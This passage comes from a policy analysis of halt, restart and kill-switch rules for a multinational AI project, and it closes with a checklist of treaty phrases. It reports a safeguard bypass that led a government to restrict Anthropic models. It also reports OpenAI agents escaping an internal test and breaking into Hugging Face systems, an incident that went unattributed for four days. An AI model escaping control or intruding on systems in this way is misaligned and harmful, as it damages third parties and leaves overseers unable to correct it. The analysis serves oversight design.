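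A halt in 2026 suggests how long such a dispute can take. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez reports that the government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a filter to block the method. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the full restoration to 1 July, nineteen days after the order. A seven-day halt would have been too short for that repair, but a thirty-day halt would have been long enough. This is only one case, and it involved released models, so it is weak evidence about training runs.

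The order also cut off people it didn't cover. It applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. A member drafting a halt order should therefore ask the engineers what else the order would stop.

### The trade concession

Under Rule A, once one member halts the run, any of the nine can demand payment for agreeing to a restart, because a restart needs all their votes. Even a government that opposed the halt may notice that its vote has become valuable.

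With the illustrative costs used earlier, a member could charge 47.5 to end a one-week halt and about 204 to end a thirty-day halt. Rule A does not limit the halt to thirty days, so at the same weekly rate a member could charge 475 to end a ten-week halt. Rule B limits a member to 47.5 unless it finds a partner. The sample clause weakens such a partnership because a halt with only two supporters ends as soon as either changes sides.

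Under rule C, no member can make an effective threat alone. Under rule D, only the United States can, unless other founders can also use the switch alone. A small founder with that power would have more leverage than its shares alone would give it, but only while the others believed it would use the switch.

### The rival

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. A leading project could therefore be about four months ahead of a rival that started from one of those downloadable models.

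Suppose that the project starts with a four-month lead and the rival never slows down. False halts over a year would shorten the lead by half a month under rule B and by 2.6 months under rule A with monthly votes. If one member refused to restart for four months, the lead would be gone, and a member with a competing programme at home might refuse for that reason.

Members under rule B know the latest date on which work will resume, so they can decide whether they can tolerate the delay. Rule C loses almost no time because it seldom stops any work, including dangerous work. Rule D lets the United States restart at once, so the United States would judge whether the danger had passed even though it has the most to lose from a rival.

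### The theft

None of the four voting rules deals with the theft properly, because a halt leaves the intruder's connection open. Under rules A, B and C, the intruder finishes the copy after ten hours unless somebody has separate authority to close the connection. The seventh paragraph of the sample clause gives the director that authority during a halt, and the treaty should also give it at other times.

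Rule D's split encryption and kill switch might help. Split encryption protects stored weights, but not those of a model in use. The kill switch would break the connection only if it turned off the whole data centre, rather than just the AI chips. Perez warns that cutting the power can also destroy the logs that investigators need.

Members can use a halt rule only once they know there is a problem. In July 2026, during an internal test, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If those agents had belonged to a joint project, its nine member governments would have gone four days without a reason to halt it, however strong their halt rights. A project therefore needs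 a public contact point where outsiders can report an attack before anyone has traced it.

### A checklist for any draft

The authority to stop work and the technical means to do so are of little use without each other. Perez had two language models classify records of AI incidents and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible, cases of fraud, deepfakes and similar harms mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while cases involving physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical capacity.

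A reader can check a draft for both by searching for certain phrases. The wording may differ, but each phrase covers a question that members would otherwise have to settle during a crisis.

| Phrase to look for | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| "ends on day … unless" | One member can keep work stopped for good. |
| "a member that does not reply counts as" | An absent government decides the outcome, or members argue about what its silence means. |
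| "… certifies that work may resume", with a named body | Members negotiate the conditions for restarting once each knows which conditions suit it. |
| "without new evidence" | A member replaces an expired halt with an identical one. |
| "at the scale authorised before the halt" | A restart becomes an expansion. |
| "of all shares, including those without votes" | The largest shareholder may reach a supermajority alone. |
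| "a halt is an ordinary decision" or "a halt is a major decision" | The largest member may decide which majority applies. |
| "any one founder" or "at least six founders", beside the kill switch | Nobody knows who may use the switch until somebody does. |
| "only the work named in the order" | A halt spreads to work that nobody objected to. |
| "a halt does not prevent" | Engineers cannot stop a theft, or hospitals lose a service. |
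| "must maintain the means to stop, and confirm that work has stopped" | The host accepts the order but cannot carry it out, or quietly ignores it. |
| "may ask only for changes to the halted work" | A member can trade safety for money, chips or market access. |
| "a no vote is not a veto" | Members with mild doubts must either block an expansion or hide their doubts. |
| "other than the member concerned" | A state suspected of cheating can block its own inspection. |
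| "when a state joins or leaves" | A threshold chosen for nine members governs twenty, or the project still needs the key of a state that has left. |
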